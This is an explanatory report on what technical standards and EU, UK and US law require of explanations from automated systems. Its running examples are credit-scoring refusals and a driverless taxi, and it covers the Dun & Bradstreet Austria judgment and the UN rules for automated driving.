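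The draft's other example, a hospital vacuum cleaner from the invented company nextVac, shows how a company might make that choice. NextVac sets its levels before designing the robot and explains why it goes no higher. It leaves out the "why" and "what if" functions because the robot needs only a few behaviours, which lights and sounds can indicate. It doesn't log the reasons for the robot's decisions, partly because the robot doesn't learn. Neither argument would apply to a taxi that runs learned software in city traffic. By the same reasoning, a taxi company would have to log the reasons for its taxi's decisions, and the investigator would then find an entry such as "object in lane" between the steam and the stop.

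An end-to-end driving model may have no such entry to copy, so the logged reason would have to come from an explanation method that could be wrong. Some drafters raised a similar doubt about whether a system should interpret events at all, since its interpretation could introduce errors that a plain log wouldn't contain. Because the levels are cumulative, a system that logs reasons must also log the sensor data. This largely solves the problem for investigators, who can check the reasons against that data, but not for passengers, who can't.

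A system complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for just one group. The taxi would therefore comply with only its greeting and door signs, even if the company provided no help page and recorded nothing. Winfield and colleagues say that it would be misleading to state only that a system complies, and that companies should report the result for each group.

### What a test of presence leaves out

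At every level, the assessor checks whether the required property is "demonstrably present". For the "why" function, that could mean pressing the button after a stop and hearing a reason. Winfield and colleagues describe no further test of whether the reason was the real one or whether hearing it benefits passengers. A strict assessor might reject "Stopping because conditions require it" because it leaves out the causes, but a lenient one could accept it.

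Suppose the company shows 100 people recordings of ten stops and asks them each time whether they would stay seated, get out or call for help. Half hear the taxi's announcements and half hear nothing, and both groups choose correctly six times out of ten. The announcements made no difference to these choices, but the taxi stays at level 3. The company then adds an instruction, such as "Stay seated, an operator is checking the road", and people choose correctly nine times out of ten. This improvement doesn't raise the taxi's level either.

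A higher level isn't necessarily more useful, because the drafters ranked the levels by how hard they are to meet. A stranded passenger might get more from a level 1 page on when it is safe to leave the car than from a level 4 function that answers hypothetical questions.

The drafters knew about much of this. They wrote that it was sometimes hard to foresee why a group would want transparency, and that without a known purpose it was hard to decide what to require or how to measure compliance. They also listed over-confidence as an open problem, citing a study in which explanations made people too confident in a model.

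There are still good reasons to test whether features are present. The draft had to cover toys, taxis and loan software with requirements precise enough for a yes-or-no answer. Two assessors can easily agree that a data log exists, while a study of passengers costs more and its result depends on who takes part. Some features also have to exist before anyone can assess their usefulness, since investigators can do little with a car that recorded no data.

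This defence works best for investigators, whose purpose is well known. According to IEEE, recorders in driverless cars showed what went wrong but not why, and a log of reasons is designed to fill that gap. The defence works less well for users, because a passenger, a patient and a child with a robot teddy bear want very different things from a "why" button.

A standard for robotaxis alone could name the passenger's purposes and test for them. The drafters hoped others would develop such specialised versions, numbered 7001.1, 7001.2 and so on. IEEE lists no active projects for the group that wrote the original 7001 standard.

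### NIST's four principles

Phillips and colleagues propose four principles for AI systems that are intended or required to be explainable. Their report separates some properties that IEEE 7001 combines in one definition, though it isn't a standard that a company can be certified against.

1. *Explanation*: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
2. *Meaningful*: the intended recipients understand the explanation.
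3. *Explanation accuracy*: the explanation correctly reflects the reason for the output or the way the system works.
4. *Knowledge limits*: the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

The first principle sets no standard for the quality of an explanation, so even "your application did not meet our criteria" might satisfy it. The second principle corresponds to understanding and the third to accuracy.

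The fourth principle is mainly about when a system should give an answer at all. In the report's example, a program that identifies birds receives a picture of an apple and responds that it can't find a bird. When the picture is blurry, it responds that there is a bird but the image is too poor to identify it. A similar message for a taxi passenger would be "Stopping for something in the road, not yet identified."

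Phillips and colleagues give two examples of how detail can make an accurate explanation less useful to some people. In the first, a neuroscience professor gives a colleague the technical details of a new finding but tells students and family something simpler. The second is the weather alert "Tornado Warning: Take Action!", which they say might not count as highly accurate by some measures because it doesn't explain why forecasters issued the warning. It is still the right message, since many people have to understand it and act quickly.

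But nothing in the alert is false. It says too little to account for the warning, and the report's third principle conflates this insufficiency with inaccuracy. Under that principle, a bank that named the wrong factor because it was easier to understand could present its false letter as a reasonable compromise between accuracy and clarity.

In comments on a draft that NIST published in 2020, Rachel Haga and Brian Vickers of the Institute for Defense Analyses objected to the draft calling regression models "self-explainable" (*Comment Template for First Public Draft*). They asked whether high explanation accuracy helps in a regression with thousands of variables if nobody can translate the explanation back into something people understand.

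Such a model is nearly useless as an answer to an applicant. If it had 3,000 variables and she spent one second on each, she would need 50 minutes to read the list, and she might still not know what to change. But the bank's software could use the same formula to find changes that would have led to approval, or the debts in her file that counted most against her. The results would be accurate because the formula made the decision. The formula can therefore be a good source of explanations even if no applicant could use it as one. The final report still lists regression among the "self-interpretable" models, which people can read directly.

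The same comments preserve a sentence from the draft, absent from the final report, which said that an explanation generally met the "meaningful" principle if a user could understand it "and/or it is useful to complete a task". Haga and Vickers pointed out that this didn't match the principle's definition, which mentioned only understanding, and they proposed renaming the principle "user understanding". The final report keeps the original name but requires only that the intended recipient understands the explanation. The draft's "and/or" would already have let an explanation pass on understanding alone, but the change removed the only mention of a task from the statement of when an explanation meets the principle.

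Haga and Vickers also asked which outputs of a self-driving car the principles cover, since a car can start its wipers, drive someone across town or alert the driver to a hazard. The final report counts a system's actions as outputs and says that for automated driving the output could be "the navigation itself". A taxi company would still have to decide whether to explain each stop, each change of route or the whole trip.

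Phillips and colleagues treat both understanding and accuracy as necessary for usefulness, but don't claim the two are enough. They describe measuring both as work in progress, so a company that accepted the principles in 2021 would still have had to choose its own tests.

### ISO/IEC and European standards in late 2026

ISO and IEC, two international bodies that jointly publish information technology standards, issued TS 6254, *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability*, in September 2025. The document defines explainability as a property that enables "a given human audience" to comprehend the reasons for a system's behaviour. Explainability under this definition depends on the audience, so a system could be explainable to an engineer but not to a passenger.

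TS 6254 describes methods and gives guidance on which suit which objectives. It lists "AI subjects" separately from "AI users", so it has a category that covers the van buyer, which IEEE 7001 lacks. It also lists completeness, alongside the audience's expertise, among the properties of what an audience needs, so completeness here is closer to sufficiency for the recipient than to a logical guarantee of the output. One part covers evaluating the component that produces explanations. According to the introduction, achieving "useful explanations" is complex, but the definition of explainability requires only comprehension.

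ISO and IEC followed this in November 2025 with standard 12792, *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems*. It defines transparency as the property that stakeholders receive relevant information about the system, and sorts that information into four levels: the social and environmental context, the system, the model and the datasets. A bank could use it to tell an auditor what a loan model is for, how it was built and what data went into it. An AI customer could use the same information to decide whether a system suits its needs. Both uses concern whole systems, whereas someone who wants to know why the bank refused her van loan needs information about one decision.

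European standards could matter more because of the EU's AI Act, a law that regulates AI systems by risk. A high-risk system is presumed to meet the Act's requirements if it conforms to the corresponding *harmonised standards*, which the European Commission requests and then cites in the EU's Official Journal. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated on 21 October 2026, reports that the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The delay was one reason the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest were still in development.

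CEN and CENELEC adopted the international taxonomy as a European standard in November 2025 (CEN-CENELEC, *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems*, 2025). The standard creates the presumption of conformity only if it is cited in the Official Journal. The European Commission reviews published standards before it decides whether to cite them (European Commission, *General FAQ*).

The planned European requirements for transparency belong to a series called prEN 18229. They had no final text in late 2026, and their place in the series has changed. In March 2026, ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a project listing from Serbia's standards institute, combined transparency with human oversight in Part 3. By August, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the German institute, listed Part 3 as covering only human oversight, with public comments due by 7 October. StandICT.eu's *AI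 trustworthiness framework* lists transparency as Part 2, but an undated DIN listing gives that number to accuracy and robustness.

Work on logging, which matters most to investigators, was further along. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) shows that Part 1, on logging, went out for comment in May. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging, had reached its final draft.

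### Which criteria the documents cover

Outside the standards, *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026), a training framework, does include a requirement to check the effect on recipients. An organisation evaluates whether the information it gives users produces "adequate understanding", including of the system's limitations and uncertainties. This means finding out what users took from the information, as well as checking that it is present. A bank that did this might discover that applicants wrongly assume their income was acceptable. It would still have to test separately whether a better letter helped them correct their files or get a loan.

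The standards differ more on accuracy than on usefulness. None of their definitions of transparency or explainability requires that an explanation help the recipient do anything better.

| Document | Accuracy | Sufficiency | Usefulness | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 7001, in the draft that Winfield and colleagues describe | Calls it "honest" and defines it as neither false nor deceptive | Not named; information must be relevant to the causes | Not defined; information must be meaningful to the stakeholder | Whether a required feature, document or process is present |
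| NIST's four principles, by Phillips and colleagues | Named and defined as a principle of its own | Discussed as level of detail, under accuracy | Mentioned but not defined; "meaningful" requires understanding | No pass-or-fail test; measurement is work in progress |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | Implied, since the audience must comprehend the reasons for the behaviour | Lists completeness as a property of what the audience needs | Named in the introduction; the definition requires comprehension | Guidance on evaluating the component that produces explanations |
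| ISO/IEC 12792 | Not part of its definition of transparency | Stakeholders must receive relevant information | Links information to stakeholders' objectives, mostly for whole systems | Provides a taxonomy of information rather than a test of explanations |

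## What the law requires in explanations to people affected by a decision

In the European Union, the legal right to an explanation comes mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Companies may make such decisions only if a contract requires them, a law permits them or the person has explicitly consented. Under Article 15(1)(h), the person can then ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

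Lawyers long disagreed about whether the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation. The phrase "an explanation of the decision" appears only in recital 71, in the introductory text, which isn't binding on its own. Article 22 mentions the rights to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union ended the dispute on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which recognises "a genuine right to an explanation".

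### A phone contract for 10 euros a month

The case began when a mobile phone company refused a woman, identified as CK in the judgment, a contract that would have cost 10 euros a month. The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her automatically and found her not creditworthy enough. She complained to Austria's data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that it did not have to tell her anything more because of a trade secret.

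The agency had told her a score and said it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court held that this wasn't enough for her to understand how the agency had arrived at the score. That decision was final, but the agency gave her no more information. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, refused to act because it thought the agency had already done enough.

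CK challenged the city's refusal, and Vienna's Administrative Court found clear indications that the profiling had classed her as unable to pay 10 euros a month, although the information she had received showed very good credit standing. If so, the explanation was not only too short but also inaccurate, which is more serious.

The expert appointed by the Vienna court listed the minimum the agency should disclose: the data it had used about CK, the formula, the value it had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert said the agency should also list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. In 2022 the Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR required this much disclosure.

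### What makes information meaningful

The Court began with the word "meaningful", whose equivalents differ in meaning between the language versions of the GDPR. The Dutch and Portuguese words mean "useful", the Romanian word means "relevant", and the Spanish and Polish words stress importance. The English and German words can mean either that the information is intelligible or that it is valuable. The Court treated these meanings as complementary, so the law, unlike the technical standards, requires the information to be useful.

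According to the judgment, the information's main purpose is to let people express their point of view on an automated decision and contest it, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons. The IEEE draft left open what the information should be useful for. A survey showing that applicants liked a bank's letters wouldn't measure whether the letters serve this purpose under the GDPR.

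| What the Court held | Paragraphs | Property it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| "Meaningful" covers useful, relevant, important and intelligible information | 40–41 | Usefulness |
| The main purpose is to let the person respond to the decision and contest it | 55–56 | Usefulness for a stated purpose |
| The explanation must cover the procedure and principles "actually applied" | 58 | Accuracy |
| Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough | 59 | Usefulness, even where the account is accurate and complete |
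| The person must be able to understand which of their data the system used | 61 | Sufficiency for the recipient |
| A court may accept a statement of how far different data would have changed the result | 62 | Sufficiency for the recipient |

The words "actually applied" rule out after-the-fact justifications. They also mean that the agency cannot rely on its claim about equal weighting if the actual profiling produced a different result from the one it told CK about. In that case, it must explain how it obtained the actual result.

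An explanation can be sufficient to account for a decision and still fall short of the legal requirement. The expert's list would probably have let a statistician recalculate CK's score, but most people couldn't do that, and the Court held that a system's complexity doesn't excuse a company from explaining it intelligibly. The judgment doesn't forbid companies from also providing a formula, and a simple one might help some people.

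The sixth point in the table describes a counterfactual explanation, though the Court doesn't use that term. The Court said the Vienna court "could" find such a statement transparent and intelligible enough, but left the decision to that court. How well a counterfactual explanation helps someone contest a decision depends on how the company words it.

Suppose the van buyer lived in Austria and her bank wrote, "You would have got the loan if you had owed $2,000 less." She knows she owes $24,000, so she would reasonably conclude that the limit is $22,000. She might then pay off $2,000 unnecessarily, when her real problem was the repaid loan still in her file. If the bank wrote instead, "You would have got the loan with debts of $30,000, but our records show $32,000," she would spot the mistake. Both counterfactuals are accurate, but only the second helps her contest the refusal.

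She could also find the mistake by asking for a copy of her data. The Court pointed out that a person's right to check whether their data are correct comes from the opening words of Article 15(1), not from the part about the logic involved. An applicant who asks only for an explanation may therefore get a good one and never see the wrong figure, so it is safer to ask for the data as well.

One company may calculate a score while another makes the final decision. In *SCHUFA Holding*, a 2023 case about a German credit agency, the Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender or other company relies heavily on it. Dun & Bradstreet therefore owed CK an explanation even though the phone company had refused the contract. But a credit agency may not know the minimum score each of its clients requires. In that case, it can tell people how different data would have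 changed their score, but not whether the change would have been enough.

Under the judgment, a company must put the person in a position to understand and contest the decision, but it doesn't have to test whether recipients understand its letters or whether people refused by mistake get the decision overturned. A judge will therefore have to estimate from the letter how useful it would be to someone with less legal training and less time.

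Twelve days after the judgment, the Austrian data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), sent a circular about it to the trade association for financial service providers. CK's case went back to the Vienna court, because the Court of Justice interprets EU law and leaves national courts to apply it.

### Trade secrets and unverifiable explanations

The case attracted attention partly because EU judges had never had to resolve a conflict between this right of access and a company's right to protect its automated profiling, as Newman (2025) reported in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria must explain automated profiling ‘procedures’*. Credit agencies have some good reasons for secrecy, because a competitor could copy a published formula and applicants could adjust their applications to it without becoming any more likely to repay.

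The Court ruled that if a company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's personal data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had normally denied access when disclosure would compromise a business or trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR doesn't allow such a general exclusion, and repeated that protecting secrets or other people's data shouldn't lead a company to refuse all information.

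This procedure can check an explanation much better than CK could have herself. An official who had the van buyer's data and the bank's two-input formula could recalculate her score before the decision step, −0.2, in under a minute. If the system were a black box, the official could have the bank change one input and run it again, then compare the result with the explanation. Neither check requires publishing the model.

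But the person who receives the explanation still has to take its accuracy on trust. The Vienna court had asked whether information counts as meaningful only if it lets the person determine whether it is accurate. It warned that the right would otherwise be useless, because any company could supply false information. The Court of Justice requires the company to explain what it actually did, but does not give the person a right to the material needed to verify the explanation. The expert's list of other people's scores, for example, would have to go to the authority or court first.

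That leaves a gap when a company gives a false explanation without claiming any secret. The authority can demand all the information it needs, but someone first has to suspect that something is wrong, so the safeguard works best when the false explanation is implausible. CK had grounds for suspicion because a very good credit rating is an implausible reason for refusing her a 10-euro contract. If the agency had falsely told her that she had moved house too often, she might have believed it.

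Even in a dispute, the person may have to argue against reasons that only the judge has seen in full. In lawsuits over stolen trade secrets, the EU's trade secrets directive lets courts restrict who sees confidential documents, but at least one person from each side and that side's lawyer must have access. The Court of Justice didn't extend that guarantee to people like CK. It left the extent of disclosure to the case-by-case balancing, so she might see all of the information or only part of it.

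### New rights for borrowers

Borrowers in the EU gained a more specific right on 20 November 2026, when member states had to start applying the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023) on consumer credit. A directive takes effect mainly through national laws. Austria's is the Consumer Credit Act 2026, which also covers "buy now, pay later" offers, according to the retail association Handelsverband's *EU-Verbraucherkreditrichtlinie* (2026).

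If a lender's credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the borrower can ask for a "clear and comprehensible explanation", which must cover the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. The borrower can also give their own point of view and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision. All three rights are part of the right to human intervention, so a borrower who finds a mistake can report it to a person.

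The directive improves on the GDPR in two practical ways. It applies when a credit assessment *involves* automated processing, so a lender can't avoid it by having an employee approve each refusal. It also requires a lender that rejects an application after an automated assessment to tell the applicant about the rejection, the use of automation, their right to a human assessment and how to contest the decision. The lender must provide this information without being asked, whereas under the GDPR's right of access, a person has to know enough to make a request.

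The directive also regulates the data behind the decision. Lenders must use relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial circumstances, and verify it appropriately. They may not take it from social networks. Checking the van buyer's repaid loan before refusing her would have helped her more than any explanation afterwards.

### The AI Act's right to an explanation

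The AI Act contains two provisions on explanations, each for a different recipient. Article 13 requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. For a loan system, the deployer is the bank. Article 13 gives the applicant nothing directly, but a bank that doesn't understand its system can hardly explain a refusal to her.

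Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that a deployer bases on the output of a high-risk AI system. The system must be listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes systems for credit scoring, hiring, university admissions and public benefits. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the decision's main elements, as quoted in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*.

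A general description of how the bank uses AI would therefore not be enough. Under Recital 171, the explanation should also give people a basis for exercising their rights, which is close to the purpose the Court of Justice found in the GDPR. The article doesn't mention accuracy, but an explanation that misstated the main elements of a decision would not comply.

*Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO* (Wendehorst and Dorffner, 2025), a legal opinion for Austria's social affairs ministry, gives the most detailed analysis of Article 86's scope. They report that the European Parliament added the article late in the negotiations, at least indirectly because of wording Wendehorst had proposed in an earlier opinion. Neither the Commission's draft nor the Council's position had included anything like it. Strictly speaking, it is the only right the Act gives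 to affected people.

Article 86 was supposed to improve on the GDPR mainly by also covering decisions in which a person takes part. A bank's refusal might fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR if an employee has the authority to overrule the score, even if they nearly always follow it. Wendehorst and Dorffner concede that much of the need for a separate right disappeared after *SCHUFA Holding* brought many such scores under the GDPR. They still think Article 86 covers more, including any use of a system that could substantially influence the result. They argue partly from the standard legal presumption that legislators don't pass rules that add nothing, but that presumption is not very strong evidence of what Article 86 adds.

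Article 86 of the EU AI Act may now add very little for consumer loans. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right to an explanation, and the Consumer Credit Directive covers credit assessments whether or not an employee is involved. Article 86 could matter more to a job applicant rejected by a recruiter who had looked at an AI system's ranking.

Some systems in the areas listed in Annex III don't count as high-risk because they perform only minor tasks. Wendehorst and Dorffner conclude that this exemption should count only if it applies to the system itself, and not if the deployer merely says that it used a high-risk system in a limited way. Otherwise, a bank could escape Article 86 simply by claiming that its system had played a minor part in a decision.

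### What the postponement did to Article 86

The AI Act was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed much of it a few days before that date. Article 13 will now apply to the systems in Annex III, including credit scoring, from 2 December 2027.

The amendment doesn't list Article 86 among the postponed provisions, and the amended text reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* keeps the general starting date of 2 August 2026. The article has therefore formally applied for four months, though it is doubtful whether anyone can use it yet.

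One reason is that Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies the systems in Annex III as high-risk is one of the postponed provisions. A bank could argue that no Annex III system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which is already published. Both readings seem possible.

The amended Article 111 gives the bank a stronger argument. Under it, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already on the market or in service before the new starting date only if the design of those systems changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this limit also covers Article 86, so a private bank that puts a loan system into service in November 2027 and never redesigns it might never owe an explanation under that article. Banks regularly retrain their models on new data, so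 the duty to explain could depend on whether retraining counts as a significant change in design. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not the design changes.

The postponement also delays Article 26(11), which requires deployers to tell people that they are subject to a high-risk system. Wendehorst and Dorffner had warned that someone who only suspects that a company used such a system can't easily claim an explanation. They suggest that if there is objective evidence that the company used one, such as evidence that these systems are common in its industry, it should have to give some account of how it reached its decision. Without the notice, more people will depend on that argument.

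The GDPR may change too. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, describes a separate Digital Omnibus Regulation that would amend several other EU data and technology laws. Agreement on the remaining parts of the package is expected in the first half of 2027, according to usd's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The Commission's original proposal would let companies refuse access requests from people who abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data. Depending on the final wording, a lender might try to use this provision to refuse a request from an applicant who wants her file mainly to win a loan dispute.

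### Britain and the United States

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since relaxed its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. Companies can now generally make significant automated decisions if they provide safeguards, whereas previously each decision had to fit one of three exceptions. Tighter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

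The safeguards are information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention and a way to contest the result. A decision counts as solely automated if no person had "meaningful" involvement in it, so the rules still apply to a bank whose employee approves refusals without reading them. People also still have a separate right to meaningful information about the logic involved. British courts may consider the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* judgment when interpreting this right, but they aren't bound by it.

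American law instead requires lenders to give reasons whether a person or a computer made the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must either state its specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to give the principal reasons for the refusal. The lender may not give obvious placebic explanations, such as saying only that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or achieve a qualifying score.

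The official commentary on Regulation B requires the reasons a lender gives to describe the factors it actually considered. The lender may not leave out a principal reason because it looks odd. If a lender using a scoring system refuses a car loan partly because of the car's age, it has to say so, even if the applicant can't see what this has to do with repaying.

The commentary requires much less on sufficiency. It advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant, and it doesn't require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against her. For example, the lender may give "length of residence" as a reason, although "too short a period of residence" would be clearer. A reason without a direction could mislead an applicant like the one Cheon and colleagues describe, who could have got a loan only by *reducing* her monthly income.

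If the refusal was based on a credit report, the US Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the lender to name the agency that supplied the report and tell the applicant that she can get a free copy and dispute any errors. If the mistake about the van buyer's repaid loan came from such a report, she could find it by getting the copy. If it was only in the bank's own records, she would have to find it some other way.

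| Provision | What the affected person can get | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Their data, an explanation of a solely automated decision, and a way to contest it | In force; amendments to the GDPR under negotiation |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | An explanation and human review of an automated credit assessment | Member states had to apply it from 20 November 2026 |
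| AI Act, Article 13 | Nothing directly; the information goes to the deployer | Postponed to 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III |
| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements | Not itself postponed, but of doubtful effect before 2 December 2027 |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Information, human intervention and a way to contest the decision | In force since February 2026 |
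| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | The principal reasons for refusing credit | In force |
| US Fair Credit Reporting Act | A free copy of the credit report and a way to dispute it | In force |

### Whether the explanations help people contest decisions

A right to an explanation can help only people who can enforce it. CK won a final court decision in October 2019, but the Court of Justice didn't rule until 64 months later. Over that time, the phone contract would have cost her 640 euros. Few people would pursue a dispute over that amount for so long, and an explanation that arrives after five years is of little use to someone who needed a phone. Later claimants should find it easier because the main legal questions now have answers.

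There is better evidence on what happens when people see the data about them. The US Federal Trade Commission's *Report to Congress Under Section 319 of the Fair and Accurate Credit Transactions Act of 2003* (2012) describes a study in which 1,001 people reviewed their credit reports with expert help. Of these, 262 found a potentially important error and disputed it, and 206 got at least one report changed. The corrections raised the credit scores of about 5% of all participants enough to put them in a better risk category, which could mean a cheaper loan.

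The participants had help that most applicants don't get, so these figures probably overstate what people would achieve alone. The study also didn't start from refused applications or test explanations of a scoring model. Still, it suggests that access to the underlying data can lead to corrections that matter, at least when people have help reading it.

Cheon and colleagues' results for American-style reason lists suggest that reasons for a refusal may work less well on their own. But the experiment used datasets and models rather than real applicants, and it concerned getting a future loan rather than overturning a refusal, so it doesn't show how many mistaken refusals such lists help people correct.

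Lenders could measure this fairly cheaply. A bank could randomly send half its refused applicants a letter with the reasons alone and the other half the same letter plus the recorded figures, such as "debts: $32,000". It could then count how many in each group reported a real error and how many had their refusals reversed. To count the errors that applicants in both groups missed, it would also need to check a random sample of the files.

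Courts may eventually have to consider a similar question in compensation claims. Wendehorst and Dorffner expect that someone who sues over a missing explanation under Article 86 would usually have to show that its absence reduced their chances of challenging the decision. A judge would have to work out what the person could have done with a proper explanation. The van buyer would have a good case, but someone whose data were all correct and whose refusal was lawful would find it much harder to show any loss.

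## What the rules for automated driving require, and for whom

A bank has to give a rejected applicant its reasons. When a driverless taxi stops for steam, a passenger who wants an explanation has to rely on a different body of law, the technical rules for vehicles, which are mostly about safety.

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum of vehicle regulators adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems, the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task within stated conditions. Canada, China, the EU, Japan, Britain and the United States all supported them, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. The rules consist of two texts with a shared technical core. UN Regulation No. 185 is for places such as the EU and Japan, where an authority approves each type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template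 for a wider group that includes the United States and China. Each country in that group decides whether to put it into national law, as Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains.

Regulation 185 can't take effect before late January 2027, although UN News expected the rules to enter into force about a month after the vote. The United Nations (2026) notified the participating countries on 30 July and gave them six months to object. If more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will fail. In the meantime, the EU has its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). The law firm Sidley writes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* that the United States "almost certainly will not" copy the global text into its regulations.

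According to Japan's representative, both texts rely less on pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its written argument that the system is safe, and its reports once vehicles are on the road. This description appears in a session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), part of a website that tracks vehicle rules.

### What drivers and passengers find out

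The draft, as quoted by Sidley, requires a system to give "immediate feedback to indicate success or failure" when someone tries to switch on automated driving. This feedback is useful because a driver who wrongly believes that the car has taken over could crash within seconds. But it only reports the result, so a driver who can't switch the system on may not learn that the rain is too heavy for it.

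In October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed requiring automated driving systems to give an actual reason when they call off a handover to the driver (summarised in GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Suppose a driver has been watching a film on the motorway and asks to drive again. The system begins a deactivation procedure, in which it checks that she is ready and then hands over. If she isn't suitably engaged when the time for the handover runs out, the system would have to end the procedure and promptly tell her that it had done so, and why. Because she had asked for the handover herself, the system could then go on driving.

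This is a strong case for requiring a reason, because the driver could otherwise think she was in control when she wasn't, and unlike a taxi passenger, she can fix the problem. How much the message helps would depend on its wording. The same group proposed that a suitably engaged driver must be in a position to operate the controls and must have responded appropriately to the handover, with her eyes on the areas that matter for driving. "You are not ready to drive" would be true if she failed any of these conditions, but she would have to guess which one. If the message were "Still driving automatically. Move your seat forward", she would know what to do.

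Regulators have neither adopted nor rejected the proposal. They discussed the next phase of work in Sydney from 6 to 9 October, and GlobalAutoRegs lists deactivation among the topics for that phase. According to GlobalAutoRegs, intermediate drafts of amendments are planned by January 2028, or sooner, and final drafts by January 2029. The amendment to the global text filed for the January 2027 meeting only corrects spellings and paragraph numbers (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Drivers may therefore wait years to be given this reason, even if nobody opposes the proposal.

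The proposal wouldn't help the passenger in the driverless taxi, who has no controls to take back. The rules do require information for users, but in October Britain listed "unclear assessment pathways" for these requirements among the problems to fix. It also pointed out that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching provision on how to assess them. An authority could confirm that a help page exists without knowing whether it must also check that passengers understand the page. Guidance on applying the rules, including those on how systems and users interact, could come up for adoption in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

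### What approval authorities find out

Authorities get much more. A manufacturer has to submit a *safety case*, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. For the taxi, one claim might be that it stops safely when it can't identify something in its lane. The argument might be that it brakes gently enough for the car behind to stop too, and the evidence might be 10,000 simulated stops and 200 on a test track. An authority can ask for more tests if it doesn't trust the simulations.

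A safety case justifies allowing a type of vehicle on the road, rather than explaining why a vehicle made a particular stop, but it can still contain explanations of how the system behaves in general. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), amendments proposed shortly before the June vote would require manufacturers to describe how a feature responds to failures, for example by switching to a backup or removing some automated functions, and to document the limits of each simulation tool. A certifier needs this kind of explanation, but a passenger would have little use for it.

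Once the vehicles are in service, the manufacturer must monitor them, investigate safety-relevant occurrences and report them to the authority. Deciding which occurrences count has been difficult. When an automated vehicle can't continue, it is supposed to reach a "mitigated risk condition", usually a controlled stop. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the engineering association SAE noted in April 2026 that the draft required a report if a vehicle failed to reach this condition when it needed to, but not if it reached the condition in an unsafe place or had conflicts with other traffic on the way.

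That matters for events like the one in Wuhan, because under the wording SAE described, a car that came to a controlled stop in the middle lane would have complied with the rule. This item would therefore not have required the company to report the stop, though another reporting duty might have. Britain still listed reporting after such stops as an open question in October. The European Commission proposed that manufacturers also have an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet, which might have helped the people stranded in Wuhan.

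### What investigators can reconstruct

The rules require a data storage system for automated driving, a recorder that gives investigators a log of what the driving system did. TRL's *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, a summary by a British transport research company, explains what such a recorder is for. Records of handovers between the system and the driver help establish who was responsible for driving. Records of fallback procedures show whether the system followed the right one. Records of braking, lights and signals help investigators work out how the vehicle dealt with other road users.

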